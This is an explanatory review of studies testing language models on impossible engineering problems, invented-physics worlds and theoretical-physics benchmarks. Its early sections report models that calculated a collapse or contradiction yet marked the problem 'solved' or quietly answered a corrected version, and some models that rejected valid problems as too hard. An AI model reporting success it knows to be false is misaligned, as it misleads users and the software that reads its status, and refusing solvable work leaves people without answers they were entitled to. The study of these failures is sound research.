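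Most of the changed problems involved an ambiguity at the middle support, where a stronger section of beam meets a weaker one. A hinge there forms in the weaker section, but the problem didn't state this rule. Using the stronger section instead raises the limit and makes 14 of the 20 impossible beams possible. The models used the weaker section on the valid beams and switched to the stronger one only where that made the problem solvable, so a misunderstanding of the rule doesn't explain the switch. Of the six beams that collapse under either reading, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected one, and Opus 4.8 rejected none.

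Opus 5, using a tool for running Python, once worked on a question with a stated load factor of 2.273. This was above the limit its code had printed for the weaker section (2.251) but below the limit for the stronger one (2.307). It used the stronger section to get an answer of −12.9 kilonewton-metres, noted that the weaker one would make this part of the question "unattainable", and reported the status as "solved".

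Yang and Wang then reran the 20 impossible beams with the support rule written out and the data declared exact. Opus 5 rejected five, up from none on the original text. In 13 of the other 15 replies, it wrote that the design was impossible and still reported "solved". Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected three, up from one, and did not mention a collapse in any reply where it accepted a beam.

A text-matching rule sorted the replies, and no person checked the results. GPT-6.1-Sol, used as a second rater, agreed with the rule on 83 of 94 sampled replies. For the replies that the rule classified as declaring the design impossible, agreement was 32 out of 38, just under the 85% that Yang and Wang had required in advance. The disagreements were about which number the model had meant as its limit. The rater found a declared violation in all 38, so the main finding looks sound, but an engineer reading the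 replies would be a better check than another language model.

### The same designs with a yes-or-no question

Opus 5 evidently detected, at least in some replies, that its beams would collapse. To test whether it could do so reliably, Yang and Wang made 40 new beams and 40 new disks, half of them impossible. They stated the support rule and declared the data exact. In some conversations they asked for full answers. In others they asked only whether the loads could rise to the stated factor without collapse, or whether the disk could reach the stated speed without bursting.

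On the yes-or-no question, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which received only the beams, rejected all 20. Neither rejected a valid design. When asked for a full answer with a single status, Opus 5 accepted 21 of the same 40 impossible designs. Gemini accepted 6 of the same 20, rejected 8 and gave no answer for the other 6.

The contrast was sharpest close to the limit. When Opus 5 had to give a full answer, it rejected none of the ten beams that were 0.03% or 0.1% past collapse. When it had to say only yes or no, it rejected all ten and approved the valid beams that were equally close on the safe side. So it could tell valid beams from invalid ones, and an allowance for rounding could explain the difference only if the model applied it to full answers but not to yes-or-no questions.

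For Opus 5, this looks much more like a reporting habit than a gap in understanding. In 10 of its 21 accepted replies, it wrote that the design exceeded the limit, and in 5 more it gave a limit lower than the stated load or speed.

By contrast, none of Gemini 3.8 Flash's accepted replies in this experiment contained a limit, so it may never have compared the load with one. The yes-or-no question may have worked because it asked for that comparison. Gemini could apply the concept of a limit when asked, but did not reliably do so on its own. In Redish's terms, it skipped the step of evaluating the result.

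Even when Gemini calculated the limit, it didn't always compare it with the stated factor. In another experiment, Yang and Wang added the collapse factor to the list of required answers for the original beams. In one problem, Gemini correctly found that a span would collapse under 395 kilonewtons and divided that by the basic load of 340 kilonewtons to get a limit of 1.162. The stated factor was 1.511, which means a load of 514 kilonewtons. Gemini reported the 1.162 limit, but it also gave a remaining moment for a beam that could not have survived and marked the problem "solved". This is a clear example of the calculation-concept gap because the same reply contains both the correct limit and a status that contradicts it. Across the 20 impossible beams in this experiment, Gemini rejected one, accepted nine and gave no answer for ten.

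Some of the full-answer questions on the new designs came with a sheet that gave the correct limit and whether the stated load or speed was above or below it. With this sheet, Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6-Luna almost stopped accepting impossible designs, rejecting 159 of 160. But a model could do this by reacting to the word "above", so the result doesn't show that the limit alone would have been enough. GPT-6-Luna also rejected at least half of the valid disks, with or without the sheet. It did better on the yes-or-no question, rejecting 14 of 20 impossible disks and no valid ones.

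### Wording, penalties and tools

The original instructions may have encouraged the habit. The model was supposed to report "cannot solve" if it "cannot give a valid answer", but three of the four answers to an impossible beam problem are valid. Because one status covered all four, a model that rejected the problem had to discard three correct answers. Yang and Wang tried a clearer rule, which called for "cannot solve" if any requested quantity had no valid value. They also tried a separate status for each answer. The table shows how these and other changes affected Opus 5 on the original designs. None of the changes led it to reject a valid design.

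| Change | Designs | Rejected without it | Rejected with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer rule for "cannot solve" | 20 beams | 3 | 10 |
| Separate status for each answer | 20 beams | 3 | 14 |
| Clearer rule for "cannot solve" | 18 disks | 13 | 17 |
| Separate status for each answer | 18 disks | 13 | 17 |
| Support rule and exact data stated | 20 beams | 0 | 5 |
| Penalty for wrong answers | 20 beams | 1 | 7 |
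| Penalty for wrong answers | 18 disks | 9 | 18 |
| Python tool | 20 beams | 1 | 0 |
| Python tool | 18 disks | 9 | 10 |

(The starting figures differ because Yang and Wang ran the comparisons on different days, and Opus 5 didn't behave identically each time.)

With a separate status for each answer, Opus 5 rejected 14 of the original beams and accepted the other six. In each rejection it declined only the answer that didn't exist, as intended, and got the other three right. It accepted five of the six beams despite writing that the load was beyond the point of collapse, although it could have declined one answer and still given the other three.

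The improvement from separate statuses also did not carry over to new designs. With separate statuses, Opus 5 rejected four more of the new beams but three fewer of the new disks than with the clearer rule alone. GPT-6-Luna also rejected fewer disks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did equally well on the beams either way.

Yang and Wang tested directly whether models accept impossible designs to save their valid answers. If so, a model should reject less often when the problem asks for more valid answers alongside the impossible one. They made another 20 impossible beams, all 10% or 30% past collapse, and used the clearer rule with a single status. Contrary to the prediction, Opus 5 rejected 14 when the problem asked only for the impossible quantity and 18 when it also asked for three valid answers. Gemini rejected nearly all the beams in every version, which left no room to see an effect.

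The penalty gave one point for a correct answer, took away nine for a wrong one and gave nothing for "cannot solve". If $p$ is the probability that an answer is correct, the expected score for answering is

$$p - 9(1-p) = 10p - 9$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.9. Both older Opus models then rejected all 18 impossible disks without rejecting a valid one. Opus 4.8 had rejected only five before. Other models just became more cautious. Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of the 20 valid beams under the penalty, after rejecting none without it. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 2 to 14 rejections of impossible beams, but it also turned away 8 of the 18 valid disks.

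The Python tool made no detectable difference to Opus 5 or Fable 5.1, the two models that received it. In 22 of the 28 replies in which Opus 5 accepted an impossible design, its code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed. Better calculation can't help much when the model already has the right number but doesn't use it to decide the status.

### A gauge that contradicts the beam

Earlier the same month, Yang and Wang (2026) had published a broader test in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*. They gave 14 models 30 pairs of problems. Each pair had a valid version and one made impossible by changing a single value or assumption. The pairs covered five kinds of impossibility, with six pairs for each. Two kinds, a load past the point of collapse and a spin test past the point of bursting, also appeared in the later study. The others were a gauge reading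 that contradicts the mechanics, a curved strip too shallow to snap from one side to the other, and a disk assumed to still grip its shaft after a test has loosened it.

In the gauge problem, a beam 7.8 metres long lies on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. Two loads press down on it, a smaller one near the middle and a much larger one towards the right end, and they make its left end rise by 3.49 millimetres. The impossible version includes a gauge reading according to which the left end has sunk by 2.84 millimetres. Four models handled this in four different ways:

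- GPT-6-Astra calculated the rise, pointed out that it contradicted the gauge, and reported "cannot solve".
- Fable 5.1 also pointed out the contradiction, but then ignored the gauge, solved the problem without it and reported "solved".
- Sonnet 5 took the reading as confirmation that the left end had stayed on the bed.
- Haiku 4.5 used the reading as the movement of the beam's end and built its answer on it.

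Only Fable 5.1's reply reaches the right conclusion but reports the wrong status. Sonnet 5 looked at the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion, as it did on 14 of the 30 impossible problems. Haiku 4.5 usually didn't examine the flaw. It also solved none of the 30 valid versions, so its failures are ordinary failures to do the mechanics, not examples of the gap.

Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Opus 4.8 rejected 7, Sonnet 5 rejected 3 and Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Skill at solving problems doesn't fully explain these differences. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16, yet GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible problems. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems and 14 valid ones, each time saying that the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

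### Eleven corrected problems

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 gave a total of 90 replies to impossible problems and failed to reject the problem in 12 of them. In all 12, the model mentioned the flaw. In 11, it then answered a corrected version of the problem and reported the original as "solved". In eight of those, the model disregarded the gauge reading. In two, Opus 5 replaced the impossible load with the largest load the beam could carry. In the last, Fable 5.1 treated a supposedly tight disk as loose and gave the pressure on its shaft as zero.

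Opus 5 made a worse error in the twelfth reply. It took the moments in the beam at collapse and subtracted the effect of removing the full load, which the beam could never have carried. The result, 126 kilonewton-metres, does not correspond to any possible state of the beam.

An engineer who reads one of the 11 corrected answers in full learns about the flaw and may find the answer useful. Suspecting the gauge is reasonable, and an experienced colleague might do the same. But software that reads only the status will treat the problem as solved. Six replies included an explanation of the correction in the "reason" field of the machine-readable block, while the other five had it only in the surrounding text. The three models clearly understood the physics, so the fault lies in what they reported.

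Opus 4.8, by contrast, failed to reject 23 of the impossible problems and mentioned the flaw in only 8 of those replies. In 5 of the 8, it still gave numbers for the impossible state, such as the moment remaining in a beam that would already have collapsed. In the 15 replies that didn't mention the flaw, it either didn't check or checked and drew the wrong conclusion. A reporting habit can't explain these 15 failures, but they don't prove that Opus 4.8 lacked the concept, since a model can fail to use what it knows.

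Language models again assigned these labels. GPT-6-Sol and Sonnet 5.5 classified the replies without being told which model had written them, and GPT-6-Astra settled their disagreements. All three were also among the models under test. The two raters agreed closely, but both could be wrong, and no human expert checked the labels. The 11 corrections have better support than the other labels because Yang and Wang also found that the numbers in each of those replies matched the solution to the corrected problem.

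The problems are few and similar. Eight of the 12 failures involve the gauge, so the total might have been four if another kind of problem had replaced it. Yang and Wang also chose the kinds of problem partly because Sonnet 5 had failed trial versions of them, which makes its low score less surprising.

### A "flawed" option and its cost

"Cannot solve" is an awkward label for a problem that a model has just repaired and solved. About a day after the first round, Yang and Wang gave four Claude models the 30 pairs again, in two versions. One offered the same statuses as before, while the other replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the model to name the type of defect and give a reason. A usage limit cut Sonnet 5's run short, so its row covers only 16 pairs. In each cell, the first number is for "cannot solve" and the second for "flawed".

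| Model | Pairs | Impossible problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

The new option raised rejection to nearly 100% but made three of the four models worse at the valid problems. Part of that drop came from false alarms, with Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each rejecting two valid problems, and the rest came from wrong or missing answers. For Sonnet 5.5, which had already rejected 27 of 30, the loss on valid problems was slightly larger than the gain in rejections.

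Opus 4.8 also rejected all 30, though it had mostly failed to mention the flaws in the first round. This suggests that the option did more than give models a label for flaws they had already noticed. The new format listed possible defects, such as contradictory data and physical impossibility, which probably prompted the model to look for them. In an earlier trial with nine of the pairs and five Claude models, the new format and an instruction to check the problem each produced 43 rejections out of 45. With neither, the models rejected 18, though Yang and Wang had collected those results on an earlier day.

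Scores can differ widely between test dates. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three earlier runs but only 12 in the new one, with the same prompt and under the same model name. Its results on the valid problems hardly changed. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether Anthropic had altered the model behind the name or whether Opus 5 varies that much between runs. Nobody has classified the 18 failures in the new run, so it isn't known whether Opus 5 noticed the flaws in those problems. In the first round, Opus 5 rejected 16 more impossible problems than Opus 4.8 (23 to 7), but in the repeat it rejected only 3 more (12 to 9).

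## Invented laws of physics: right direction, wrong number

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict what happens in worlds with unfamiliar laws of physics. In one world, the models never got the direction of a change wrong, but they got its size wrong more than a third of the time. This is nearly the reverse of the engineering tests, where several models calculated a beam's limit correctly but still reported an impossible design as solved.

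### Three worlds and four stages

Zhang changed the laws because a model can answer many ordinary physics questions from memory. In the simplest world, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration, so a steady push moves a block at a steady speed, and the block stops when the push ends. Another world follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavy things fall faster than light ones and a cart moves only while something pushes it. These ideas appear often in training text, mostly as examples of mistakes. In the hardest world, Decay World, everything an observer measures about a closed system shrinks by 1% per second, including the swing of a pendulum, the temperature of sealed water, the spin of a top and the radius of an orbit.

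The models had to work out these laws for themselves, in four stages:

1. Induction: the model reads 10 or 12 observations in everyday language and proposes rules that explain them.
2. Formulation: it rewrites its rules so that someone else could apply them.
3. Prediction: it applies the rewritten rules to five new situations.
4. Review: it rereads its earlier answers and looks for mistakes.

Each stage ran in a fresh session, and only the text of the model's answers carried over. At the prediction stage, the prompt included the model's own rules but no longer included the observations.

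A Claude model and a GPT model judged each answer separately, using criteria that Zhang had fixed in advance. If they disagreed on more than 25% of the verdicts for a world, a human settled the disputed cases. This happened in all three worlds, and neither judge was reliably better. In the first audited round for each world, the human sided with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disputes about Aristotle's mechanics, but with the Claude judge in 10 of 12 about F = mv.

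Each model went through each world five times. To pass, a run had to get through the first three stages, including all five predictions. In the two easier worlds, it also needed a well-organised set of rules without repetition.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotelian mechanics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
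| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The total for F = mv makes the models look worse at physics than they were. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five runs and failed three of them only because its rules were repetitive or poorly connected. Without that requirement, which Decay World didn't have, the models would have passed 9 of 15.

One Aristotelian prediction involved a feather in an airless chamber. Aristotle held that a vacuum is impossible, so the expected answer was to reject the scenario. One Opus 4.7 run instead predicted that the feather would fall straight down. That is a harsh reason to fail a run, since none of the 12 observations mentions empty space.

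### A flywheel in Decay World

The Decay World observations include three measurements. The swing of a weight on a spring shrinks from 10 centimetres to 3.7 in 100 seconds. Sealed water cools from 353 kelvin to 319 in 10 seconds, and a top slows from 100 radians per second to 60.5 in 50 seconds. All three give the same fraction that remains after each second:

$$\left(\frac{3.7}{10}\right)^{1/100} \approx \left(\frac{319}{353}\right)^{1/10} \approx \left(\frac{60.5}{100}\right)^{1/50} \approx 0.99$$

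One of the predictions is about a flywheel that starts at 200 radians per second. After 100 seconds its speed should be

$$200 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 73\ \text{radians per second}$$

According to Zhang, models that got such numbers wrong most often assumed that energy was what decayed, and worked out the measured quantity from that. Suppose a model does this with the flywheel. A wheel's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so if the energy keeps 99% of its value each second, the speed keeps $\sqrt{0.99}$. The model would then answer

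$$200 \times 0.99^{50} \approx 121\ \text{radians per second}$$

The wheel does slow down, so the direction is right, but this speed is about 65% too high. A top that lost energy at this rate would still be turning at 78 radians per second after 50 seconds, but its measured speed was 60.5, which rules out the assumption.

The same wrong assumption gives the right answer for a cup of tea that starts at 400 kelvin. The tea's temperature is proportional to its heat energy, so both rules predict 219 kelvin after a minute, and testing only the tea would not reveal the mistake.

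Four of the five predictions required a number, for a total of 60 numerical predictions across the 15 runs. The models got 37 right. The other 23 had the right direction but the wrong size.

### What the right direction is worth

Zhang concludes that models are good at judging the direction of physical effects, but that their calculations go wrong when one rule must cover several kinds of system. The counts support the first conclusion less than they appear to, because the observations state that swings, temperatures, spins and orbits shrink, and all four numerical questions are about a quantity that shrinks. A model could get every direction right by answering "smaller" each time. Working out whether a star is approaching or receding takes more thought. Still, the models' answers at least reflected the invented physics, since under ordinary physics perfectly insulated tea would stay hot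 forever.

The wrong numbers aren't clearly failures of calculation either. In the flywheel example, 121 is the correct result of a calculation that starts from the wrong idea about what decays, which is a modelling error in Redish's terms. Models had already failed the formulation stage in 11 of the 15 Decay World runs, so some of their wrong numbers may have followed correctly from bad rules. But bad rules can't explain every wrong number, because two Opus 4.7 runs and one GPT-5.5 run passed the first two stages and then failed at least one prediction. One Gemini run failed both stages and then got all five predictions right.

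This result counts against a blanket claim that language models calculate without understanding, because here the number was what went wrong. It doesn't support the opposite claim, that they understand but can't calculate. A model that predicts a slower wheel and assumes the wrong thing is decaying has understood part of the situation but missed a concept.

Invented laws take away the formulas a model has practised, but that alone doesn't seem to make calculation the harder part. F = mv is also an invented law, and none of the 45 numerical predictions there had the wrong direction or used the ratio from ordinary physics. For example, a stone dropped from a tower twice as tall takes twice as long to land in that world, but only about 1.4 times as long in ours. The F = mv questions need little more than doubling and halving, and several observations state the proportions. Decay World needs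 powers of 0.99, but models have certainly practised the same mathematics for radioactive decay. A likelier difficulty is that the familiar formulas are still available but no longer apply. The two worlds differ in too many ways for Zhang's results to show whether this is the cause.

The review stage usually missed the errors. Among the runs with a mistake in the first three stages, the model wrongly reported no mistake in 5 of 6 for F = mv, 7 of 9 for Aristotle and 10 of 15 for Decay World. But it saw only the earlier answers during review, so it could compare the flywheel with the measured top only if one of those answers included the measurement. The counts are also small, with five runs per model in each world.

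### Experiments in a simulator

In *PhysMent*, Chan, Jha and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference with ordinary physics. They put seven models in 105 simulated scenes and gave them 26 tools for actions such as pushing an object, letting time pass or reading a speed. A model had to experiment to find out what it needed, then submit one answer within 5, 10, 15 or 20 rounds. In some scenes it had to identify which object had a certain property, such as which of several spheres was hollow, or describe what happens, while in others it had to give a number.

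Chan and colleagues report that the models did significantly better on comparison and observation than on calculation, but they give no separate scores for these question types. They group the scores by scene difficulty instead. "Easy" scenes take at most three steps in the simulator, and "hard" ones take more, with later steps depending on earlier readings. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and its last three columns are averages over the four round limits.

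| Model | All scenes, 5 rounds | All scenes, 20 rounds | Easy, one concept | Hard, one concept | Hard, several concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51 | 51 | 81 | 37 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 67 | 72 | 15 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 41 | 25 | 25 | 72 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42 | 53 | 67 | 7 | 32 |
| GLM-5 | 47 | 49 | 61 | 2 | 47 |
| Kimi K-2.5 | 27 | 56 | 50 | 5 | 40 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 27 | 28 | 33 | 2 | 23 |

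Every model did better on hard scenes with several concepts than on hard scenes with one. Chan and colleagues infer that the main difficulty is carrying out a long experiment, not understanding the physics. The two groups of scenes may also differ in other ways, such as how many ask for a number.

Part of the advantage on comparison questions comes from their format. A model that guesses between two objects is right half the time, while a numerical answer normally has to be within 5% of the correct value to count as right.

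On numerical questions, models used wrong formulas or took the wrong values from the simulator, and some submitted an intermediate step as their final answer. One scene, for example, asks for a disk's angular velocity and energy two seconds after a twist, and for both again after a second twist. A model that stopped at the first angular velocity would have a correct number that doesn't answer the question. In the two-missile problem, ChatGPT instead reached the right answer of 500 miles and kept calculating.

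Chan and colleagues also describe six recurring failures, which cover everything from experiments to the form of the answer:

- Answering too early. DeepSeek R1 had to find the angle at which a block starts to slide. It calculated friction from the block's position without ever changing the slope.
- Simulating too little time. Qwen 3.5 watched a pendulum for 0.1 seconds, although one swing back and forth takes 2.8 seconds.
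- Using the wrong value. The task gave a disk's mass as 2 kilograms, but GPT-5.5 used the simulator's value of 3.14.
- Answering in the wrong form. GLM-5 gave a ratio where the answer key had the number of an object.
- Naming the wrong object. GLM-5 correctly worked out which rope was under more tension and gave that rope's number, but the key had the number of the weight hanging from it.
- Trusting the simulator over theory. Kimi K-2.5 gave two equal blocks the same push, and the one labelled "high friction" went 40 times as far. It wrote that this contradicted physics, then gave the simulator's answer.

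Some of these errors are faults in the test. GLM-5 got the ropes right, and the task had asked for a rope. The friction values in Kimi's scene were set incorrectly, so its answer was true of the blocks it had pushed. PhysMent marked that answer wrong, but Zhang's test rewards this kind of answer, which relies on a strange observation over a textbook.

### When software fits the numbers

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) included two of Zhang's models in a test of invented laws where the numbers were the easier part. Models ran experiments in 22 simulated worlds with unusual forces, then had to explain the law in words and submit a program that predicts how particles move. A model could propose a formula and leave the constants to fitting software.

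GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions of the 11 models, with a typical error about a fifth of Opus 4.7's. Its explanations were no better, scoring 0.59 out of 1 against Opus 4.7's 0.61. When it could run more than four rounds of experiments, its predictions kept improving but its explanations did not. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as the model settling on a formula early and adjusting the constants without rethinking the idea behind it. This pattern is much closer to the calculation-concept gap than to its reverse, although GPT-5.5 also got numbers wrong in Decay World.

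A model that predicts well but gets a low mark for its explanation hasn't always misunderstood the law. In one two-dimensional world, Qwen3.5 found a force that falls with the square of the distance and predicted the motion almost perfectly. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, gave its explanation 5 out of 10 for not identifying a "fractional Laplacian", a mathematical operator that generalises the one behind ordinary gravity. In two dimensions, this operator with exponent $\alpha$ produces a force proportional to $1/r^{3-2\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is one half, this is an inverse-square force with a constant of $1/(2\pi) \approx 0.159$. Qwen3.5 estimated 0.16, so it had probably found the right law and lost marks for not using its formal name.

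Newer models still struggle with invented laws when nobody tells them to look for one. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 12 models explore simulated rooms, 14 of which had one altered law. GPT-6-Astra correctly identified the law and backed it with experiments in 16.7% of its runs in those rooms, and the other 11 models never did. In one room, GPT-6-Astra established the direction of a force, that two red balls attract each other, but not how the force's strength depends on distance.

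GPT-6-Astra can find such numbers. In another room, it worked out that pushing or throwing a ball switches off a hidden force for exactly ten units of time. But it typically stopped exploring after about 40 of its 100 turns, and raising the limit to 500 made no difference. When Yang and colleagues told it that the laws might be different and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6% and it used fewer turns.

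## Advanced theoretical physics: what the strongest models still get wrong

GPT-6-Astra rarely discovered a hidden law by exploring a simulated room, but it does much better when the laws are known and someone else has chosen the question. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 50 unpublished problems from current research in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. With web search and calculation tools, GPT-6-Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of them, for an average of under three dollars each. Without web search, it and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46.

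GPT-6-Astra was right on several other problems where it had first seemed wrong. When the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. No model solved the one remaining problem, which gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it.

### What 98.7% measures

*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, also from October 2026, tested 39 models on quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. Its benchmark, QFT-Bench, has 75 problems that range from hard graduate coursework to easy research. The answer to each is a formula. A program checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to the official one, and Claude Opus 5 judges the answers that the program can't match.

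Opus 5.5 got 74 of 75 final answers right (98.7%). GPT-6.1-Sol got all 75, and twelve models scored above 95%. The program alone confirmed only 54 of Opus 5.5's answers, and an older Claude model judged the other 20 correct. Those judgments are probably reliable, since the same model's verdicts matched those of human experts 98% of the time in a sample of 60 responses.

Opus 5 also sorted the wrong answers into four classes. The table shows each class as a percentage of all wrong answers, for the higher-scoring half of the models and for the rest.

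| Class | What went wrong | Top half | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Wrong physics or wrong method | 23.4 | 47.2 |
| Calculation | Right method, but a slip in carrying it out | 21.6 | 18.6 |
| Strong-prior | A familiar result or convention replaced the one in the problem, or the model's own result | 23.4 | 13.4 |
| Instruction-following | No answer in the requested form, or a different quantity | 31.5 | 20.8 |

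Conceptual errors still make up nearly a quarter of the failures in the top half of models, but those models seldom failed. Judging from the scores, a model in the top half made about one conceptual error in 75 problems, while a model in the bottom half made about eleven.

Some of the labels are debatable. In one problem, GPT-5.6-Luna had to estimate how fast the integral for a Feynman diagram grows at high energy. A Feynman diagram shows particles as lines that meet at points called vertices. In this theory, every vertex joins two electron lines and one line for a heavy relative of the photon. An internal line has a vertex at both ends and an external line at only one, so for $V$ vertices

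$$2I_e + E_e = 2V, \qquad 2I_A + E_A = V$$

where $I$ counts internal lines, $E$ counts external ones, and the subscripts stand for the electron and the heavy photon. Luna got the first equation right but left out the 2 in the second. In $d$ dimensions of space and time, it then correctly derived from its two equations that the growth rate is

$$D = d + (d-1)V - dE_A - \frac{d-1}{2}E_e$$

The mistake shows up in the simplest diagram, where two electrons exchange one heavy photon. It has two vertices and four external electron lines, but no closed loop, so there is nothing to integrate and $D$ should be 0. Luna's formula gives $D = d$, which is 4 in ordinary spacetime. The study classifies this as a conceptual error, but Luna had just counted the electron lines correctly, so it may have been a slip. Either way, the model didn't test its formula on an easy case.

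### When a familiar formula replaces the question

Strong-prior errors come closer to the calculation-concept gap, because sometimes the model has the correct result and gives it up. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, had to find the charge that belongs to a certain symmetry, in a theory with both electric and magnetic charges. It correctly derived

$$\mathcal{Q} = \frac{Q}{e} + \frac{\theta e g}{8\pi^2}$$

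where $Q$ is the electric charge, $g$ the magnetic charge, $e$ the basic unit of electric charge and $\theta$ a constant. Then it multiplied everything by $e$, so that the first term would be the ordinary electric charge, and answered

$$\mathcal{Q} = Q + \frac{\theta e^2 g}{8\pi^2}$$

The problem fixes the normalization by stating the symmetry transformation explicitly, including a factor of $1/e$. For a particle with $Q = 3e$ and no magnetic charge, the correct answer is 3, the number of charge units, but Kimi's formula gives $3e$, the charge itself. Both quantities are meaningful, so Kimi didn't misunderstand the physics, but it answered the usual textbook question instead of the one in the problem.

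Opus 5.5 did something similar in one of Chandra and colleagues' problems, where it used starting values from a relevant published paper instead of the ones the problem specified. It didn't make this mistake without web search, so the paper was probably the cause. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight GLM 5.3 made a cruder version of the error. They used formulas from a paper on five dimensions to solve a problem about black holes in four. Chandra and colleagues count this among the errors that would have been obvious to an expert.

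For *PHYSICS* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues collected 1,034 problems from the exams that physics students must pass before starting doctoral research. They have since tested newer models on the set. GPT-6-Astra got every part right in 90.4% of the 602 test problems without figures, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small, mid-ranked model, did so in 75.1%. They then analysed 173 of Qwen's wrong answers. In one, on the Doppler effect, Qwen correctly chose the relativistic formula but dropped the Lorentz factor because of a guess about which textbook chapter the problem belonged to.

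For a source that moves directly away at speed $u$, the Doppler formula from the hydrogen example can also be written as

$$\frac{\lambda_{\text{obs}}}{\lambda_s} = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{u}{c}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the Lorentz factor, the same $\gamma$ as in the problem about the zinc block. At half the speed of light the wavelength grows by a factor of 1.73, or 1.5 without $\gamma$. The light is redshifted in both cases, so dropping the factor spoils the number and leaves the direction intact. For a source that moves across the line of sight, though, $\gamma$ is the entire effect, and a solver who drops it would predict no shift at all.

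Qwen's reason for dropping it concerned the question setter, not light. The children who calculated the captain's age may also have been working out what their teacher wanted. But this is one of 19 errors in a class that Zhao and colleagues use for all kinds of unjustified assumptions, so it doesn't show that Qwen often reasons this way.

### The errors of a mid-ranked model

Qwen's mistakes are more varied than those of the best models:

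| Type of error | Wrong answers | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong physical law or missing effect | 40 | 23.1 |
| Misread figure | 35 | 20.2 |
| Calculation error | 28 | 16.2 |
| Correct physics, but an unsuitable or conflicting final answer | 28 | 16.2 |
| Unjustified assumption | 19 | 11.0 |
| Misunderstood question | 19 | 11.0 |
| Incomplete answer | 4 | 2.3 |

The largest error type is a failure of physics knowledge, which fits the pattern for weaker models on QFT-Bench. The percentages aren't comparable, because the two studies defined their categories differently. The error type with correct physics also includes some cases that look like the reverse of calculating correctly but missing the meaning, in which Qwen described the result in words when the question required a formula.

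One calculation error had a physical consequence that Qwen could have noticed. A dipole, which is a pair of opposite charges a small distance apart, sits above a grounded metal plate. Qwen correctly set up the energy, which in full is

$$U = -\frac{p^2(1 + \cos^2\theta)}{64\pi\varepsilon_0 z^3}$$

for a dipole of strength $p$ at height $z$, tilted by $\theta$ from the vertical. The energy is lowest when the dipole points straight up or down. Qwen lost the minus sign while simplifying, which turns the lowest energy into the highest, and answered that the dipole settles at 90 degrees, parallel to the plate. A positive energy that shrinks with distance would also mean that the plate pushes the dipole away. In fact a grounded plate attracts any charge nearby, so the sign alone shows that something went wrong.

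### What a final answer can carry

A well-chosen number can test whether a model understood the situation. One problem from Chandra and colleagues concerns axions, hypothetical particles that might turn into light inside a material. The material in this problem can absorb energy only in portions of 16.6 electronvolts. The problem asks how often the process happens for slow axions of 25 and 15 electronvolts. The 25-electronvolt axion can give 16.6 electronvolts to the material and leave 8.4 for the light. The 15-electronvolt axion doesn't have enough energy, so its rate should be zero. A solver who didn't notice this could put 15 into the same formula and get a rate for producing light with −1.6 electronvolts of energy.

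With web search, GPT-6-Astra missed only the differential equation, so it got both axion rates right. Here the correct number is also the conceptual conclusion, so grading the final answer is enough.

Checking final answers also catches a model that gives up on a valid problem. Without web search, GPT-6-Astra missed four problems, two of which it wrongly rejected as impossible. It had not wrongly rejected any of the beam and disk problems, but those included all the information it needed, while some of these research problems depend on formulas from papers that it could no longer look up.

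Before releasing their problems, Zhao and colleagues removed every request for a proof, an explanation or a drawing, because a grader can't easily check those against a reference. That removed 752 of 3,482 sub-questions, more than a fifth. They kept short statements in words, but these make up only 9% of the final answers. So a model can score 90% on these problems without explaining what a result means.

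QFT-Bench penalises a model for stopping at the wrong quantity. In a theory like the one for the Higgs boson, GPT-5.6-Terra correctly found that the mass $m_A$ of a particle satisfies $m_A^2 = 2g^2v^2$, where $g$ and $v$ are constants of the theory. If a problem asks for the mass, the answer is $\sqrt{2}\,gv$, which is about 4.2 when $g = 1$ and $v = 3$. A model that reports 18 has given the mass squared, and the judge marks it wrong.

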